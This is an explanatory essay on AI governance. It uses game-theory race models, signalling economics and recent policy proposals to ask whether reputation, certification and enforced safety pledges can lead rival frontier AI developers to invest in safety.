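# Whether reputation and certification can make competing AI developers act safely

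## Why rival developers may neglect safety, and what reputation and certification could change

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the world's most capable AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers, investment, researchers and the lead in capability. Each also decides how much to spend on safety, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and misuse, and delaying a release when tests reveal a problem. This work takes money and time, so a company that does less of it may reach the market sooner.

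No single law compels every developer to take the same care, so much of the effort to restrain them relies on voluntary schemes such as public ratings, pledges, outside audits and certificates. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this proposal. People in the industry object that a developer that slows down may hand commercial leadership to a rival, a risk that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets out to measure. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, without penalties, on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

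Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the objection applies even to companies that would all prefer safer products. If one developer cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once they do, the ranking is about the same as before, but every model is riskier.

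In most industries, competition doesn't keep eroding safety because buyers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, and partly because much of the harm would be an externality, meaning it would fall on people other than those whose choices caused it. They illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Brake failure could have injured pedestrians, who had no part in buying the cars.

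### The race as a small game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled this worry as a game simple enough to work through by hand. Two developers race W steps towards a decisive lead in some field of AI. In each round, a developer chooses either safe development, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which costs nothing extra and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two also share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, much larger than b, and if they tie they split it. A developer that skips precautions in every round has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. A developer that skips them half the time runs half that risk.

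With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100, a developer that is always careful needs 100 rounds to finish, while one that is always careless needs about 67. We can compare the two by their average earnings per round.

Two careful developers tie. Each gets half the prize, which comes to 50 a round, plus half the market (2), minus the cost of care (1), so 51. If a careless developer meets a careful one, it wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which makes 150 a round, and its speed gets it 2.4 of the market's 4. That is 152.4, but it keeps the money only with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.6 its expected payoff is therefore about 61. The careful loser gets no prize, only the remaining 1.6 of the market less its cost of 1, or 0.6. Two careless developers split everything, 75 + 2 = 77 each, and at p = 0.6 they can expect 30.8. The general formulas, which Han, Pereira and colleagues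 (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, give in this simplified form, make it easy to try another level of danger:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff per round | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/2W + b/2 − c | 51 | 51 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 61 | 38.1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) | 30.8 | 19.3 |
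| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 | 0.6 |

At p = 0.6 the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by skipping precautions whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both took them. Against a careful rival, a developer gets a payoff of 61 by skipping precautions and 51 by taking them. Against a careless rival, it gets 30.8 by skipping them and almost nothing by taking them. So both skip them, and each gets 30.8 instead of 51.

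At p = 0.75 the same formulas produce an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. A developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, by 51 to 38.1, but still does better by being careless if its rival is careless. Mutual care and mutual carelessness are therefore both stable. With these numbers, care is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is more than about 59 per cent likely to be careful.

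Real people playing such a game seem to respond more to each other than to the risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people paired online as rival companies, with the same speed advantage and market payoffs but a prize of only 100. The researchers had predicted more safe play when the maximum risk of disaster was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Unsafe play was instead associated with the rival's last move and with falling behind. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the registered predictions had failed, so they are suggestive at best. Players could also see exactly what their rival had done in the previous round, while AI companies can usually see much less of what their rivals do.

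### Where private and collective interest conflict

When the prize is this large, the market terms hardly matter, and two careful developers together earn more than two careless ones if B/2W > (1 − p)sB/2W. Developers as a group are therefore better off without unsafe development when its risk, p, is greater than 1 − 1/s, which is one third when s = 1.5.

To study which policy developers would adopt, Han and colleagues model a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is earning more. Safe development is more likely than unsafe development to take over if the sum of its payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe one is higher. If we again count only the prize, this condition is B/2W > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/2W), which reduces to p > 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78.

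The two boundaries divide the values of p into three zones. When p is under a third, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, carelessness spreads and the developers collectively earn more as a result. When p is over 0.78, in the compliance zone, care spreads because the risk of ruin is too high to be worth taking. The dilemma zone, in between, is the only one where private and collective interests conflict, because carelessness spreads even though all the developers would earn more by being careful.

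Both worked examples fall in the dilemma zone. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when p is about two thirds, well before the zone ends, so an assurance game can still go wrong. A developer with no idea what its rival will do puts the chance that the rival takes care at 50 per cent, below the 59 per cent it needs to take care itself.

Adding competitors makes the problem worse. The lower boundary stays the same, but the upper one rises to about 0.88 with three developers and 0.94 with five, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one careless developer, and the careless developer wins.

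### When a disaster harms everyone

In the basic game, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk. This assumption is generous because it means a careful company can fully protect itself and disasters never harm the public. "Collective interest" in the three zones means only the developers' average earnings.

In a supplement to the 2019 paper, Han and colleagues let the disaster also destroy some or all of what a careful rival has earned. For a short race with a large prize, this does not move the boundaries, because the careful loser was earning only 0.6 a round and had almost nothing to lose. A real company that falls behind still has a business to lose, and its owners and staff still have to live in the world after the disaster. In a long race, where the careful developer has more at stake, sharing the damage makes unsafe development more common, because being careful no longer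 protects it.

Shared danger also encourages free-riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. If one developer's caution lowers the risk for all, each would rather leave the caution to the others. Gan models this by assuming that a catastrophe at any developer destroys what every developer has at stake, so each bears only part of the risk it adds by moving faster.

Counting harm to the public can also extend the dilemma zone down to risks that the companies would happily run. At p = 0.2, deep in the innovation zone, two careless developers earn about 62 each per round, and two careful ones earn 51 each. If carelessness also causes a large enough loss to bystanders, it is no longer the better outcome for society, but the developers' own payoffs stay the same.

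### What reputation, certificates and pledges supply

Voluntary schemes try to change developers' incentives from outside, using tools such as standards, certification and testing. A standard is a written set of requirements, such as a list of tests a model must pass before release. Certification, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines it, is written assurance from an independent body, the certifier, that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. (ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards but leaves certification to others.) Testing is narrower than certification. A laboratory may measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, and a certifier then has to judge whether the result meets the standard.

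So a standard supplies a yardstick and a certificate supplies information. Neither rewards or punishes anyone by itself.

Developers are rewarded and punished through reputation, meaning what others believe about a developer's conduct from its record, together with the business, staff and goodwill that depend on that belief. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe reputations as linking past behaviour to expectations of future behaviour. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, separates two mechanisms that economists call reputation. In one, which Cabral prefers to call trust, people deal with a company repeatedly and stop if it cheats them. In the other, people are unsure what kind of company they are dealing with and revise their opinion as evidence comes in. A customer who leaves a developer after a scandal may be carrying out a threat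 or may have learned something about the developer, but in either case the customer must first hear about the scandal.

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge that no law requires and no court enforces as such. It gives outsiders a definite standard to hold the developer to, which makes a breach easier to recognise. Any consequences for the developer then depend on how other people respond.

The race game gives a sense of how large these effects would have to be. In 2019, Han and colleagues included a crude form of reputation: in each round, a developer's unsafe conduct is exposed with some probability, and if exposed, the developer earns nothing from the market that round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that safety concerns put customers off the product. This barely matters in the 100-round race. Even if exposure were certain in every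 round, a careless developer would lose only its 2.4 from the market and keep its chance at the prize. At p = 0.6, its payoff against a careful rival would fall from 61 to 60, still well above 51.

If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers earn nearly all their income from ordinary business. With p = 0.4, a careless developer competing against a careful one earns about 1.45 a round if it is never exposed and 0.73 if it is exposed half the time, while two careful developers earn 1 each. Whether carelessness is more profitable than care therefore depends on how often it is exposed. It also matters which kind of race AI companies are in, and Askell and colleagues allow that it may have no finishing line, with firms competing indefinitely to stay ahead.

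If the prize is large, a loss of reputation has to reduce the prize itself to deter carelessness. A careless winner might, for example, lose about a sixth of the prize, B, because governments and large customers refused to deal with it. At p = 0.6, it would then earn no more than if it had matched its rival's care, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

Certificates change how careful developers expect their rivals to be, so their value depends on which game the developers are already playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that a rival is careful doesn't help, because a developer's payoff is still 10 higher if it is careless. In the assurance game, such proof can be enough to make a developer act carefully, because it raises the developer's confidence that its rival will be careful above the 59 per cent needed.

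People disagree about what voluntary schemes can do. Optimists expect customers, investors and staff to reward safety once they can tell which developers practise it, making safety profitable. Others think a pledge changes a developer's behaviour only if breaking it is punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges with this kind of punishment to a game-theory model of the AI race. Sceptics think the rewards of winning will undermine any scheme that lets each developer choose its own speed, as Gan concludes about the White House accord.

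## The view that reputation and certification can make safety pay

A company that expects to sell its products for many years usually has good commercial reasons to make them safe. Askell and colleagues begin with this ordinary case. A company that deals repeatedly with the same customers and regulators will consider the future cost of an unsafe product when it sets its safety budget. People who think voluntary schemes can work want AI developers to have the same incentive.

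In 2019, Askell and colleagues did not think developers faced the full cost of their systems' failures. Buyers could judge a model by its failures after release, but that is too late if a failure is irreversible. Courts cannot make a company pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages does little to prevent the largest disasters. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and a company can move abroad if one country's rules are stricter. Developers may also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident one will spend too little on safety even if it would bear the whole cost of a failure. If AI progress came in a sudden leap, the developer that made it might gain such an advantage that its customers' opinions no longer mattered.

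They still think rivals can cooperate on safety, and they identify five things that would make a developer more willing to take care. One is confidence that its rival will be careful too, and the others are changes to the payoffs from the four possible outcomes. The race game gives an example of each payoff. In these examples p = 0.6, so a developer that always skips precautions has a 60 per cent chance of ruin.

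| What encourages care | Payoff per round in the race game | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust: more confidence that the rival will take care | | Audits and certificates that the rival can see |
| Shared upside: a higher payoff when both are careful | 51 | Buyers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure: a smaller loss from being careful alone | 0.6 | Buyers who stay with a slower but safer developer |
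| Low advantage: a smaller gain from being careless alone | 61 | Buyers, courts or regulators who penalise unsafe products |
| Shared downside: a lower payoff when both are careless | 30.8 | The same penalties, applied to both |

Outsiders can reward or penalise developers only for conduct they know about. Developers can inform them by explaining release decisions, letting outsiders visit, or paying people to find faults in their systems. Askell and colleagues call openness "critical in allowing reputation to play its stabilizing role in cooperation". They suggest that rivals increase it gradually, each revealing a little more as the other does, so that neither can gain much by cheating at any one step.

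They also regard a company that seeks only profit as a worst case. Founders and employees often care how their products affect people, which usually gives a company another reason to be careful. Treating companies as if they only wanted money may even make them behave that way.

### How large a penalty has to be

If outsiders detect careless development with probability q, and the developer then loses L per round in contracts, staff or investment, its expected loss per round is qL. Against a careful rival, a developer's payoff before this loss is about 61 if it is careless and 51 if it is careful, so care becomes the better choice once qL is more than about 10. If both developers are careful, neither then has a reason to become careless.

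Two careless developers may have no reason to change. If its rival is careless, a developer earns 30.8 by being careless too and only 0.6 by taking care, so taking care is the better choice only if qL exceeds about 30. When qL is between 10 and 30, the developers are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other. A scheme of this strength therefore makes it possible for both to settle on taking care, but they may also both stay careless.

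Within that range, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful:

| Expected loss from carelessness, qL | How likely the rival must be to take care |
|---|---|
| 15 | 75% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 26% |

Penalties and certificates can therefore support each other. With an expected loss of 15, a developer will skip precautions if it thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to be careful, but will take them if a credible certificate raises that estimate to 80 per cent. Without a penalty, the developers would be back in the prisoner's dilemma, and the same certificate would not change their choices.

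Rewards work the same way as penalties. If customers paid a developer an extra 10 per round for visible care, mutual care would be stable, just as it would be with an expected loss of 10 for carelessness. An extra 30 would again be enough to end mutual carelessness.

A larger penalty can't always make up for poor detection, because a developer can lose only what it has. Suppose a careless developer loses everything it has earned if it is caught. Outsiders then need to catch carelessness only about one time in six to keep two careful developers careful. If both developers are careless, outsiders would need to catch carelessness about 98 per cent of the time to get one of them to change, because a developer that takes care alone earns almost nothing anyway. Reputation is therefore much better at preserving good conduct than at starting it, at least when the race has a large prize.

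### What a good name is worth

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, why a company might keep its promises even if no court could make it. Customers pay a trusted company more than it costs to deliver what it promised, and they leave if it cheats. Suppose the company earns an extra π a year this way and discounts future income at a rate r. Its future premiums are worth π/r today, so it stays honest if

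π/r > G,

where G is what it would gain by cheating once.

Suppose a developer earns an extra $20 million a year because customers trust its safety testing. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that extra income is worth $200 million today. If skipping the tests for its next model would save $150 million but lose customers' trust, the developer would do better to run them. But if customers had only a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the expected loss would fall to $100 million and skipping the tests would pay.

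The developer also has to expect to stay in business. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a rival takes the whole market for good. The same premiums are then worth only about $35 million, even if customers are certain to discover any cheating. Reputation is therefore a weaker incentive when one company can win the market permanently than when companies expect to compete indefinitely.

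The extra $20 million has to be profit left over after the developer has paid for the tests. If the higher price only covers the cost of testing, the developer loses no profit when it loses its customers' trust.

Customers in this model punish a company that cheated them, but a developer may expose the public to a risk while giving its customers exactly what they paid for. Its reputation can protect bystanders only if customers or employees care about harm to other people or expect to be harmed themselves.

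### When a certificate separates careful developers from careless ones

Customers won't pay more for safety if they can't recognise it. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) call this a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers might pay 100 for a model from a careful developer and 60 for one from a careless developer. If half the models are of each kind and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay 80. A careful developer whose costs are 90 then loses money and either spends less on safety or leaves the market. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think investors have a similar problem. They cite a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only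 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

A certificate could solve this problem if careless developers found it too expensive to get. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which education can identify able workers because they find it less costly to acquire. If a certificate is worth V to a developer, only careful developers will seek it when

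cost to a careful developer < V < cost to a careless developer.

Suppose a certificate brings in $50 million of business. A careful developer, which already has secure computers and good test records, can pass the assessment for $20 million. A careless one would have to spend $80 million to disguise its failings, so it doesn't apply. But if the certifier reads only the developer's own paperwork, the disguise may cost just $30 million. Both kinds of developer will then get certified, and buyers won't be able to use the certificate to tell them apart.

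This distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, but it doesn't necessarily change how either behaves. To persuade a careless developer to reform, the certificate has to be worth more than the combined cost of reform and assessment. If taking proper care costs $25 million, that combined cost is $45 million, which leaves a profit of $5 million. Reform is the developer's best choice under the strict assessment, but under the weak one it can make $20 million by faking, so it will do that instead. A more valuable certificate wouldn't help, because it would increase the profit from faking by the same amount.

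Attaching a promise to pay damages can make a certificate cheaper for careful providers than for careless ones. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models this for providers who certify that people can still take over when an AI system fails. A competent provider expects to pay damages less often than an impostor, so the promise costs it less. If an insurer covers the damages and charges both the same premium, the promise costs both the same and no longer signals competence. AI developers could make a similar promise about accidents, but insurers would have to check their practices and charge careless developers more.

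Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, used research on other industries to work out what an AI certificate would need. They think outside checks are especially useful for qualities that buyers can't easily observe. For example, bias becomes apparent only over many uses, and buyers can't see how thoroughly a developer tested a system before releasing it. A certifier with access to the company can look into both, and the prospect of being checked gives developers a reason to improve.

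The conditions Cihon and colleagues set for certification fit the signalling model well. Qualified, independent assessors should gather their own evidence and keep checking afterwards, which makes safety harder to fake. The process should be light enough that careful developers don't stay away. Failing must harm a company, so certifiers may have to persuade customers to penalise companies that fail, and some customers must want certified products. Malta's government launched a voluntary programme for AI systems in the summer of 2020, expecting demand from public bodies, businesses and consumers, but nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote in May 2021.

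Cihon and colleagues warn that a certificate can fail in two ways even if companies want it. The certifier may approve a developer that doesn't meet the standard, a danger they consider greatest when developers certify themselves. Or the developer may meet a standard that doesn't achieve its purpose, perhaps because it improves one thing and makes another worse. An AI certificate is especially prone to the second failure because a good test for one generation of models may be useless for the next. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular updates and more attention to how a developer is run, which changes more slowly than the technology.

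They also think that, apart from any effect on customers, certifying research programmes could help rival groups trust each other while developing very advanced AI.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, make a more commercial case. They want a body independent of the AI industry to assess systems in actual use and publish results that buyers can compare. It would look for evidence of benefits as well as risks, and would award certificates at several levels. The lowest level would rely mostly on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results and incident records, so developers could join without having to produce all the evidence anew.

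Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that large customers would create demand for an AI certificate. They point to SOC 2, an independent audit of how well a company protects its clients' data. No law required it, but it became effectively mandatory once big businesses began asking suppliers for it. They admit that an AI certificate may have little effect if buyers care more about price, convenience, speed or brand, so they want it written into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices.

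The comparison with SOC 2 only partly supports the case for certification. Businesses asked for SOC 2 audits to protect their own data. A certificate showing that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon mainly protects other people, so a private buyer has less reason to insist on it, though a government buying on the public's behalf has more. Assessing products in use would also miss dangers that arise inside a developer before it releases anything.

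### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a safety-minded company can improve its rivals' conduct by competing with them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) suggested that if safety research also made models more valuable, developers would have a reason to invest in it. The company now calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the aim is to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

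Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, explains how recruitment can do this. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they admired a particular practice, and he asks those who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he thinks people underestimate these pressures because they are informal and spread across many separate decisions.

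Recruits are well placed to reward developers for safety. AI researchers can judge a developer's practices better than most customers can, and a developer that loses them to a rival falls behind in the AI race. A company stops standing out for a practice once all its rivals have adopted it, but it still has a reason to keep the practice, because it could lose recruits by dropping it. The argument requires that enough sought-after researchers care about safety and can tell whether a company has adopted a practice or only announced it. Amodei gives no figures for how often rivals changed their practices rather than just showing interest.

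Some evidence suggests that rivals copy each other's safety measures. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that promised stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of capability. Reviewing the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had introduced filters like its own to block help with biological weapons. The timing fits Anthropic's explanation that they followed its lead but doesn't prove it, since the companies faced other pressures too. Publishing a framework also costs much less than delaying a profitable model, so this doesn't show that rivals would copy more expensive safety measures.

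According to the same review, Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but its models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which left it with a weak case. It also concluded that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI hoped that other developers would copy the new policy's public risk reports but worried that they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

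Setting an example can also hurt the developer that sets it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes its model's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and to people who might sue it, while a developer that says little avoids both problems. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models another drawback. A laboratory that finds hard evidence of a dangerous capability can help others prepare by warning them, but the warning may also suggest to a rival that the laboratory is ahead and lead the rival to invest sooner. If the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it warns only when doing so reduces the expected risk overall. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but it also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Praise for openness could act like such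 a payment, and then a laboratory's willingness to warn would no longer show that warning made everyone safer.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a first step that should avoid most of these drawbacks. A laboratory would publish who has the power to stop a system, who made each important decision, and how much time it spends checking its systems compared with building them. This would invite scrutiny, but it needn't reveal anything about the laboratory's capabilities or slow it down. They call this a start rather than a solution, because a laboratory can slow only its own work.

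Amodei accepts a similar limit. He thinks a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. He relies on competition for the practices that recruits and customers reward, but wants industry-wide coordination, with government support, to limit the pace of AI development. His November essay proposes legislation that includes such limits, along with compulsory testing and audits.

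## The view that pledges work only when breaking them is punished

Some people think safety pledges should be voluntary but that developers who break them should be punished. Han and colleagues gave this view its clearest formal support in 2021, when they added a pledge to their race game. In their model, the pledge makes careful development common in the dilemma zone, where private and collective interests conflict.

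Developers sign this pledge voluntarily, but unlike the White House accord, it becomes binding once both have signed, with a penalty for breaking it. The model's results therefore provide little evidence about promises that a company can break without penalty.

### How the pledge works

Before the race starts, each developer decides whether to commit to safe development in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one of them then skips precautions, the other can punish it by slowing it down from the next round, but this slows the punisher too. Han and colleagues don't say exactly what the punishment would be, though they suggest that legal contracts could enforce the agreement, or that cheating could damage a developer's public reputation.

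Developers in the model choose among five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs the pledge? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Takes care if its rival signs, skips precautions if not, and punishes cheats |
| Non-punishing signer | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always skips precautions |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always skips precautions |
| Careful non-signer | No | Always takes care |

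As before, developers tend to copy whoever is earning more. In the innovation zone, where the risk of ruin is low, most become open risk-takers. Punishers prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone. In its upper part and in the compliance zone, most developers take care without signing a pledge.

In the race game, the pledge helps because developers earn less if they refuse to sign, even though nobody penalises them for refusing. At p = 0.6, and leaving out the small deduction for making the pledge, two signers that keep their word earn 51 each per round. An open risk-taker that meets a punisher earns only 30.8, about 20 less, because the punisher, having no agreement, skips precautions too. Against a rival that signs, only a developer that signs and then breaks its word can get the tempting payoff of 61 for being careless while the other is careful.

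Punishment is meant to remove the payoff from breaking a pledge. In one case that Han and colleagues study, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. If it starts in the second round of a 100-step race, the punisher finishes in about 142 rounds, while the cheat would need 198 and so loses the whole prize.

In another case, punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. The punisher then stops moving, and the cheat wins after 198 rounds with an expected payoff of about 20 a round. That is still far less than 51, so a developer whose rivals are all punishers has no reason to cheat. But if cheating is already common, two cheats earn 30.8 each when they meet, while a punisher that meets a cheat earns nothing. A few punishers can't spread in such a population, which fits the finding that inefficient punishment lets in developers that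 pledge and cheat.

Signers who don't punish cause a different problem, because they benefit from the deterrent while leaving the punishing to others. If every signer did the same, a cheat would get its 61 again. An outside institution, such as the European Union, could punish cheats instead. Han and colleagues found that this worked about as well as punishment by rivals, but that a smaller speed penalty was less effective in the dilemma zone.

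Han and colleagues' scheme punishes developers that promise care and fail to deliver it, but not those that refuse to promise anything. It is meant to leave room for the risks worth taking in the innovation zone, which a powerful, easily imposed punishment for all unsafe development would discourage. Regulators may not know which zone a new technology is in until it is too late to change course. An optional pledge doesn't require them to know, because developers that expect little danger can refuse it openly.

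### How much depends on the assumptions

With only two developers, one refusal cancels the agreement. With three, the signers have to decide how to respond if one developer refuses. Counting only the prize, three careful developers earn about 33 each per round at p = 0.6. If two keep taking care while the third refuses, the third can expect 60. If the two also skip precautions, all three get 20, so the third would rather sign. A pledge can therefore get everyone in a larger group to sign if they all threaten to abandon it when anyone refuses. But if they carry out that threat, a single holdout makes every developer unsafe. Han and colleagues expect similar results for larger groups but leave pledges among more than two developers to future work.

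They also assume that signers notice cheating immediately. Suppose instead that a cheat stays hidden for a while before punishment slows it to 0.5 and its rival to 0.7. It still wins the race if it stays hidden for 37 rounds. When the risk of ruin is high (p = 0.6), winning this way is better than keeping the pledge only if the cheat stays hidden for about 60 rounds. At p = 0.4, about 40 rounds are enough. Detection can therefore be fairly slow and still deter cheating when the work is very dangerous, but it has to be faster when the danger to the cheat itself is smaller.

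The model covers only short races with a large prize, where a developer that loses speed can lose almost everything. In the million-round race described earlier, where developers depend on their ordinary income, the same punishment at p = 0.4 would cut the payoff for breaking a pledge from 1.45 a round to about 1, which is what the developer would have earned by keeping it. A penalty that is ruinous in a short race may therefore be only just enough to deter cheating in a long one.

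The most important assumption is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. The case for letting developers refuse to pledge depends on it. At p = 0.2, two careless developers together earn about 21 a round more than two careful ones, so neither wants a pledge, even if their carelessness harms bystanders by more than that. Penalties for breaking pledges can't help here, because neither developer makes one. A government could require developers to be careful, but then the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

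### Private regulators and what to pay them for

In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more compulsory arrangement called regulatory markets. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and licenses private regulators to check whether companies achieve them. Every AI company covered by the scheme must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete for business, which should encourage them to find better and cheaper ways of testing AI systems. The regulators may also be able to fine companies, require audits or revoke a company's licence.

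In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compared two ways a government could pay such regulators. One is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, so that the public pays only for results. Under the other, which they call vigilant incentives, the government pays every regulator but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

In their model a regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing. A diligent regulator spends 1 more per company than a lax one and catches a careless company 60 per cent of the time, while a lax one never catches any. The companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to take care. With a government payment of 1.2 per company, the regulators' profits are:

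| What the companies do | Bounty, diligent | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, diligent | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take care | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Take care only if the regulator is diligent | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Never take care | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Bounties fail because good testing deters the conduct that regulators are paid to find. If companies behave whenever their regulator is diligent, a diligent regulator catches nobody and loses 1, so regulators stop investing and the companies become careless again. Under vigilant incentives, a diligent regulator facing the same companies earns 0.2 and a lax one earns nothing.

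This doesn't solve the problem completely. Once companies always take care, a lax regulator earns 1.2 and a diligent one 0.2, so regulators may become complacent and unsafe conduct may return. If companies never take care, diligent regulators lose money under either scheme. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this result, because regulators then give up in cases where the risks are low and companies should be free to take them. They found that a government regulator with the same ability to detect carelessness would eliminate it throughout the dilemma zone, but would also punish more companies for taking worthwhile risks. That drawback matters much less if AI accidents do a lot of harm to the public, so the case for a market over a government regulator is weaker for the most dangerous systems.

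Vigilant incentives also require a government that can discover what its regulators missed. If it discovers only some of these failures, a lax regulator will often keep its payment. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than five in six failures before regulators earned more by being diligent than by being lax with companies that take care only when they have to. A larger payment would lower the required rate, but in the model too large a payment leads to more over-regulation.

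Reputation can create the same bad incentive as a bounty. If auditors win future work mainly by exposing unsafe companies, an auditor that deters unsafe conduct will have few companies to expose. Bova and colleagues recommend that ratings of auditors reward truthful reporting instead.

On this view, voluntary pledges have a place within a regulatory market. Private regulators could enforce agreements among developers, and this would make the agreements more credible because signers would expect the regulators to catch cheats. But such agreements would still not cover harm to the public, so the government would have to set its own targets for that.

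### Proposals for licensed verifiers

American lawmakers have begun to turn these ideas into bills. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would check developers against safety outcomes set by the state. The nonprofit Fathom has written model legislation for them, drawing on a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. AI Frontiers instead supports a system based on compulsory insurance, partly because developers would typically choose and pay their own IVOs.

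California's SB 813 would have created a voluntary program in which developers that met the standards of a private body, accredited by the state's attorney general, earned a shield from tort liability (lawsuits seeking damages for harm). The only consequence of failing or never applying would have been going without the shield. The bill failed in the 2026 session.

Connecticut adopted a weaker version in May 2026 as part of a broad AI law. The law creates a voluntary multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. A certificate will help a company defend itself in court but will not fully protect it, and a company without one loses only that advantage.

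Both schemes reward developers for passing but add no new penalty for failing. Legal protection is worth only as much as the lawsuits it prevents, so it may be valuable to a company that expects many ordinary claims for injury or damage. It gives much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* divides the problem similarly. Fathom supports voluntary certification for harm to people and property, rewarded by legal clarity, access to insurance and a market advantage. It wants compulsory verification for catastrophic dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. It also wants verifiers to test the models, not just confirm that a developer has done what it said it would.

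The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make IVO assessment compulsory for some developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer would have to retain an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risks. The summary describes no legal protection for developers that pass, so a favourable assessment would mainly keep them in compliance with the law.

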